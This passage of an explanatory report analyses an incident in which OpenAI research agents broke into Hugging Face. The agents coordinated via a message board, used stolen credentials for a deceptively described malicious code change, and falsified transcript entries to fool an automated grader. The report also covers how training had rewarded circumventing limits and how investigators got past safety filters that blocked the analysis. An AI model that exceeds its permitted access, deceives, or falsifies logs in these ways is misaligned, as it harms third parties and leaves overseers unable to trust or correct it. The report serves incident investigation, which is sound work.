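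The second figure is lower because some transcripts in the dataset are incomplete. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's working environment, which erased the most recent part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. Some transcripts also seem to end too early. In an invented example, investigators might sample 100 messages and trace 98 to agents in the dataset, but find the action that wrote the message for only 92. Coverage would then be 98% by author and 92% by action. With a sample of 100, the true share by action could be anywhere between about 85% and 96%.

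The messages survive on the board, so the gap in the evidence about what they said is less serious than it sounds. The investigators lost the records of the reasoning behind those messages and of whatever else the agents did at the time.

This test can reveal a gap only if the agent left a message on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably be missing from the transcripts too, since OpenAI had searched for the board's address. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the software service. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully, and they also found agents exchanging files elsewhere on the internet, though apparently much less often.

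Agents could also have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. In the transcripts, the investigators found agents trying to edit or delete messages, but no attempts that succeeded. By 19 July, however, agents had gained administrator access that would have made deletion fairly easy, and the investigators had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. They still thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, partly because the agents had little reason to.

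### Estimated times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated the action times and checked their method against the exact times OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions.

The time estimates are good enough to follow the attack from hour to hour. They show, for example, that the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one of them found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. They are less useful for events a few minutes apart. Suppose one agent posts a discovery at 12:04 and a second agent makes a similar one at an estimated 12:02. If that estimate could be wrong by five minutes, the second agent may have copied the first or made the discovery on its own. An investigator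 would have to check whether the second agent's transcript shows it reading the first agent's post before making its own discovery.

### Falsified transcripts

In small, easy-to-spot tests, agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Tamper-evident storage does not help with entries that were false when they were written.

Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had missed large-scale falsification. They looked for subtler or more extensive cases and found none. An agent would have to get much better at falsification to go from these crude tests to hiding all evidence of its actions, and the investigators would have expected to see some attempts in between. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search thoroughly. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, not people, and they seemed uninterested in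 disguising their reasoning traces, where they often discussed these plans openly.

The investigators still could not rule out falsification, because a successful attempt might leave no trace. The AI classifier they used to search for falsified entries had also missed some known ones, including one by the agent that started the message board. Other falsified entries may have been in the missing pieces of transcripts. The investigation stopped at 13 July, and after that date agents broke further into OpenAI's systems, which may have given them new ways to alter stored transcripts.

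OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or only attempts to rewrite existing entries, which Wijk and colleagues did not see succeed either.

Other parties' records could partly settle whether the transcripts are accurate. If a transcript shows a harmless command at the moment Hugging Face's server received an attack from that agent, the transcript is false. For actions that never left OpenAI's systems, an investigator would need a log from an OpenAI machine that the agents could not control.

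### Reading two billion words

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was 2 million, the 1,300 transcripts contained about 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them free access worth about $400,000.

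These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was difficult to check. Wijk and colleagues expect that some errors remain. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

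The AI analysts also often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look innocent. One AI analyst's summary of the episode did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. A reader of either analysis could have underestimated how serious the episode was.

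GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by giving some of the transcripts to another company's model and comparing the answers, although both models may miss the same things.

Some results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. An AI classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts. Earlier searches had given about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the grading. Anyone who quotes either figure should explain what it counts.

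Hugging Face used AI for its reconstruction too. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. According to Hugging Face, the analysis took hours instead of days. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, and the company turned the filters off. An investigator without the company's cooperation would need a model they could run themselves, as Hugging Face did.

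### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI could have intervened almost two weeks before the attack. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the software service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

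The agents carried on until their traffic knocked out the service on 4 July. OpenAI then investigated again, found an administrator account that the agents had created, and replaced the service with a fresh copy. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

A violation log would record this breach as caught, because the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified the source. But they did not treat it as a reason to stop the test. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the message board was. It also accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. An even earlier signal came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

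An investigator judging the decision of 27 June would need to know who made it, what they had been told and why they let the run continue. A log of the agents' actions doesn't include any of this, which is why Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to record such decisions too.

The repair made the earlier events harder to study because the fresh copy of the service started without the old messages, although OpenAI preserved the old storage. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

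### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also searched reasoning traces from past training to find out why the agents behaved this way. It found cases in which training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward because its answer matched. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface offered no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

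These episodes could have taught the model to look for ways around its limits. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Total unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI believes this came from training that had encouraged agents to cooperate through an official tool.

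A reward for a program that matches the original looks reasonable, unlike the reward for users' clicks in the GPT-4o update. The problem is visible only in the record of how the agent obtained the match, so a developer has to keep training transcripts as well as the reward definitions.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The model was probably also becoming more capable during training, which could have increased the probing even without these rewards. A better test would be to repeat part of the training without those rewards and compare the two models. OpenAI also searched for behaviour it had learned about from the incident, so it may have missed other kinds. Wijk and colleagues could not check any of this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

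### Limits on what the investigators could ask and publish

The investigation excluded several subjects besides training. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had responded, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had the most to lose on these questions, and for most of them the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publishing theirs, and their agreement did not cover checking it.

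OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from reasoning traces, down from more than 100 in their private report to the company. It removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement partly by being open about it. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They also point out that OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data after they found gaps, and that it shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. They think this sets a good precedent.

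The investigators also knew that a report that was too uncomfortable could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Air crash investigators don't face this problem, because airlines can't refuse to hand over flight recorders.

Because the investigators had seen what OpenAI removed, the opening statement largely resolves the objection to OpenAI's right to redact, at least for readers who trust them. It doesn't resolve the concern about limited scope, because the investigators can't vouch for evidence they didn't examine.

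### How the access compares with the 2025 proposal

OpenAI provided a good part of what Ezell and colleagues had asked for a year earlier in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*:

| What the proposal asks for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, with small gaps and no times for individual actions |
| System documentation and access to the system | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers and use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no access to the main model |
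| Information about the agent's tools | Answers to questions and extra data on request, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

Lack of access to the main model probably limited the investigators most. With access, they could have given the model an impossible task with and without a message board and measured how much the board changed its behaviour. OpenAI had good reason to withhold a model that had just broken into another company, but it could perhaps have run such a test for them in an isolated system.

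Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups: how developers built and trained the system, the context in which it worked, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgment. The investigation covered the context and the agents' errors fairly well. It identified the impossible tasks and the shared message board, and described how agents talked themselves into joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task. How developers built and trained the system was mostly outside its scope.

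The investigators also needed an invitation from OpenAI to get access, whereas under the proposal investigators would request it themselves. OpenAI decided which questions they could pursue.

### Evidence on public websites

A security company later found further evidence without being invited to investigate. Its monitoring turned up two public collections of files that the agents had used for storage. *Dead drops in public*, the company's sponsored article on the security news site SC Media, lists 544 items, of which the company retrieved 510. The agents had uploaded them over about eight and a half hours of an attack that lasted roughly 108 hours. The files included tools for collecting much more than benchmark answers, and the company believes a search for answers does not explain all of them. The agents may have had broader aims, or they may only have searched everywhere because they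 did not know where useful information might be.

On 25 September 2026 another group, Swarm traces, published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Three of its eight authors had learned earlier that month that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. While investigating, they found that the agents had left pieces of their scripts in public web links. The group scanned millions of links, reassembled more than 80,000 scripts, and released them after removing credentials and personal data.

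Hugging Face confirmed to the group that the scripts duplicated material from its own investigation. This suggests that its reconstruction had missed little material of this kind, although Hugging Face made the comparison itself. But it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months and contained credentials that worked until Hugging Face revoked them in July.

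The scripts show what the agents tried to run, but not why or whether it worked. In some scripts, agents tried to remove traces of their work. This may have been to hide from Hugging Face, or to keep one agent's files from getting in another's way. The reasoning traces from those runs might show which, but OpenAI has not made them public.
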